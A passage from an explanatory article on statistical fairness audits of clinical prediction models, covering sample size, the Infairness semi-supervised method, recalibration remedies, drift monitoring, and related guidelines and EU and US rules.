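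They recommend reporting the number of ill people in the smallest group and the minimum detectable difference next to every gap. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable difference predicted fairly well which characteristics would reach significance (a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for the gap alone). However, a gap smaller than its minimum detectable difference can still be significant. The gap by race was 27 points, less than half its minimum detectable difference of 60, but it was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, probably because the significance test pooled three sets of simulated patients and also covered false positive rates, while the formula uses only the ill people in the smallest group.

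Combining characteristics makes groups even smaller. Among the single characteristics and planned combinations, the largest gap was 70 points, between groups defined by race and insurance. The smallest of these 14 groups had about three ill people on average. With three ill people, a group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The more groups of this size an auditor compares, the more likely one is to have a very low rate by chance. Roy and colleagues didn't test these gaps for significance and don't present them as findings.

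Before an audit, a hospital that wants evidence of fairness can choose the largest gap it would accept, such as 5 points. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With few labels, the interval will be too wide and the audit will be inconclusive. Matos and colleagues found that fairness researchers rarely consider how many people their studies need and rarely report confidence intervals.

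### Using unlabelled patients in the audit

Semi-supervised methods can also help test a model for unfairness. Gao and Gronsbell developed one called Infairness, which combines a small labelled sample with data from many unlabelled patients.

1. Experts label a random sample of patients. For everybody else, the auditor has the model's score, the patient's group and perhaps other details such as age and insurance.
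2. Within each group, the auditor fits a small regression model to the labelled patients. It predicts whether a patient is ill from the score, from whether the audited model flagged the patient, and from the other details.
3. The regression gives every unlabelled patient a probability of being ill.
4. The auditor adds up these probabilities to estimate the group's error rates, then compares the groups.

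For the true positive rate, the calculation for each group is

$$\text{Estimated true positive rate} = \frac{\sum_i D_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The sums run over the group's unlabelled patients, *m* is a patient's estimated probability of being ill, and *D* is 1 if the audited model flagged the patient and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a hospital has 200 labelled women and 10,000 unlabelled ones, and the model flagged 1,000 of the unlabelled women. By chance, the labelled sample contains 25 flagged women instead of the expected 20. Of these 25, 15 are ill, as are 4 of the 175 women the model didn't flag. The labels alone give a true positive rate of 15/19, or 79%. For simplicity, the regression uses only whether the model flagged each woman, so it gives flagged women a 60% probability of illness and the others 2.3%. Among the unlabelled women, we would then expect about 600 of the 1,000 flagged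 and 206 of the other 9,000 to be ill, for a true positive rate of 74%. This estimate is lower because it corrects for the surplus of flagged women in the labelled sample.

They can't correct everything, because the estimate of 2.3% still comes from four ill women. If the experts had found six, the estimated true positive rate would have been 66%. Details such as age help if they predict illness better than the model's score does.

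Unlike training on pseudo-labels, Infairness doesn't turn a 60% probability into a certain "ill" or count the 10,000 unlabelled women as if experts had examined them. Its margin of error reflects the small number of real labels. Gao and Gronsbell also prove that its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, even if the regression has the wrong shape. This is because the regression includes the flag, which makes its average prediction almost exactly match the average label among flagged patients and among unflagged patients.

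Gao and Gronsbell tested a model that identifies depression from the hospital records of intensive care patients in Boston. Experts had labelled 872 patients, and another 28,766 had no label. The audit compared White patients, who made up 73% of the total, with everyone else, and also used age, sex, marital status and insurance. Infairness cut the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates by at least 43.5%. Because the margin of error depends on the square root of the variance, it shrank by about 25%. The hospital would have needed about 1,540 labelled patients to get the same precision from labels alone.

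The audit found no significant gap by race, though again there may have been one. The extra precision made more difference in a second audit, of a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. With 500 labelled and 64,740 unlabelled images, Infairness cut the variance of the estimated gap in true positive rates between men and women by 61%, and its results suggested that a real gap might exist.

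Infairness covers error rates, predictive values, accuracy and the Brier score, but not the ECE. It also needs a reasonable number of labels in each group. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smallest group, its confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should, as did those of the other methods. If the labels treated as expert labels were made by a machine, Infairness will only give a more precise measure of agreement with that machine.

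### Precise but wrong

An earlier semi-supervised audit method, which Gao and Gronsbell call beta calibration, assumes that the relationship between a model's score and the chance of illness follows a particular family of curves. In their simulations, it was the most precise method when the data fitted this assumption. When the data didn't fit, it substantially underestimated the gap, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time.

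Increasing the number of labels from 400 to 1,000 made this worse, with fewer than 40% of the intervals containing the true gap. Extra labels narrow an interval, but if the method's assumption is wrong, it narrows around the wrong number. A hospital using this method could become more certain that an unfair model was nearly fair as it collected more labels.

Infairness avoids that assumption but assumes instead that the labelled patients are a random sample. Suppose the hospital in the example had labels only for those unflagged women whom doctors had tested because they looked unwell. If 10% of the tested women were ill, the regression would predict 900 ill women among the 9,000 without a flag, instead of about 206. The estimated true positive rate for women would fall from 74% to 40%. If the men's labels did come from a random sample, the audit would show a large gap between men and women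 that might not exist. The large number of unlabelled patients would make this false result look more reliable.

Gao and Gronsbell note that the method remains valid if the auditor fixes the number of labels for each group and chooses patients at random within each group. How the labels are divided can matter more than the choice of statistical method. Suppose a hospital can afford 400 labels and 10% of its patients belong to a minority group. A simple random sample would include about 40 of them. If the hospital instead labels 200 minority patients and 200 others, the variance of the estimated gap between the groups falls by 64%, assuming that results vary about as much from patient to patient in both groups. That is a bigger improvement than Infairness achieved in the depression audit, and the hospital can combine the two approaches.

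An auditor may also want to label a larger share of patients with high scores, because they are more likely to be ill. This violates the random-sampling assumption, but the auditor can correct for it by reweighting, since the scores used to select patients are on record.

### When better calibration doesn't narrow the gap

If an audit finds a gap in error rates, one possible remedy is to recalibrate the model for each group. Roy and colleagues tested this in 48 runs, with three sets of simulated patients for each of the 16 diseases. They compared patients with different types of insurance and measured the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either true or false positive rates. Matos and colleagues advise against this kind of combined number, which doesn't show whether missed cases or false alarms changed.

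| | Average gap in error rates | Runs in which the gap shrank | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51 points | | 0.064 |
| Recalibrated for each group | 52 points | 19 of 48 | 0.058 |
| Recalibrated, with a separate threshold for each group | 22 points | 48 of 48 | 0.058 |

Recalibration improved the ECE in 33 runs, but it reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 and widened it in 28. On average, the gap hardly changed. To see how recalibration can widen the gap, suppose a model finds 80% of ill patients in each of two groups, but only because it overestimates everyone's risk in the second. Correcting the second group's probabilities moves some of its ill patients below the threshold. The model might then find 80% of ill patients in the first group and 60% in the second, although its probabilities are now right for both.

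Separate thresholds reduced the gap in every run because Roy and colleagues chose them to do so, while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose. That doesn't make them the better remedy. Two patients with the same risk can get different treatment, which is another instance of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, and the hospital has to know each patient's group to apply the thresholds. Whether a remedy suits the decision matters more than how many runs it improved, and in synthetic data that number depends on how the researchers generated the patients.

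Roy and colleagues also report that the calibration error in the worst bin averaged 0.34, about five times the ECE, and conclude that predictions were badly wrong in parts of the risk range. Some of that error must be due to chance, because half of their groups had 308 patients or fewer, spread over ten bins. The worst of ten small bins will often show a large error even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

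Another part of their audit tried to determine whether a gap arose because the model relied too heavily on features that stand in for a disadvantaged group or because the group's labels were unreliable. When the researchers specified the relevant features and only one cause was present, the test identified it correctly in all 144 cases. When they specified unrelated features, the test missed the real cause in all 48 runs. It reported no important disparity in 36 of them and attributed the gap to unreliable labels in the other 12, with no sign in its report that anything was wrong. An auditor who uses a tool like this should state which features it examined, because a finding of no important disparity means little without that information.

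### Repeating the audit

A model that passes an audit can become unfair later, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Matos and colleagues describe models that predicted complications after surgery for American veterans. The researchers built the models on data from 2013 and tracked their performance for ten years. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White ones, so the gap between them grew.

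Roy and colleagues tested an automatic alarm for such changes. It calculated the gap between insurance groups for every 1,200 simulated patients and went off if the gap stayed above its usual level for long enough. At a middle setting, it detected 40 of 48 deliberately introduced changes, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, but also raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm that works well at one hospital may work poorly at another, so each hospital would have to set its own alarm.

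The alarm also requires the true outcome for every patient. That is realistic for deaths and readmissions, which hospitals record anyway. But when an expert has to confirm the diagnosis, a hospital can't repeatedly label 1,200 patients, so it would have to rely on small random samples and would notice changes late.

### What guidelines and laws require

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness measure. The search took place in November 2023, before the main guidelines on the subject appeared.

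TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for articles about clinical prediction models, asks researchers to report performance for important groups of patients, with confidence intervals. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, gives reviewers questions for judging whether a study's data and methods are sound and whether its patients resemble those the model is for. STANDING Together, a 2024 set of international recommendations on health data, asks the creators of datasets to record who is in them and who is missing, and asks developers to check how their models perform for groups at risk of harm.

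These documents aren't laws, and none sets a maximum gap or a minimum number of labels for each group. Matos and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together treat fairness with "caution and minimal specificity". They attribute this to researchers' still-poor understanding of fairness measures. A study could report an AUROC for a group with three ill patients and still follow the checklist, as long as it also reported the very wide confidence interval.

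A 2024 US federal anti-discrimination rule applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding. As adopted, it requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It doesn't require them to audit error rates or calibration. Checking inputs can also miss problems, since the cost-based algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

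The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk. Their training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the systems are for, and developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, a system's instructions must also describe how it performs for particular groups. The Act doesn't specify how many people from each group the data must include.

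These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, have until 2 December 2027. In the original Act, this category covers credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. High-risk AI that is part of a product the EU already regulates has until 2 August 2028. Under the original Act, this category included many medical devices.

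The same amendment may make audits easier. To compare groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to each one, but European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity and health. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment, which is already in force, extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.
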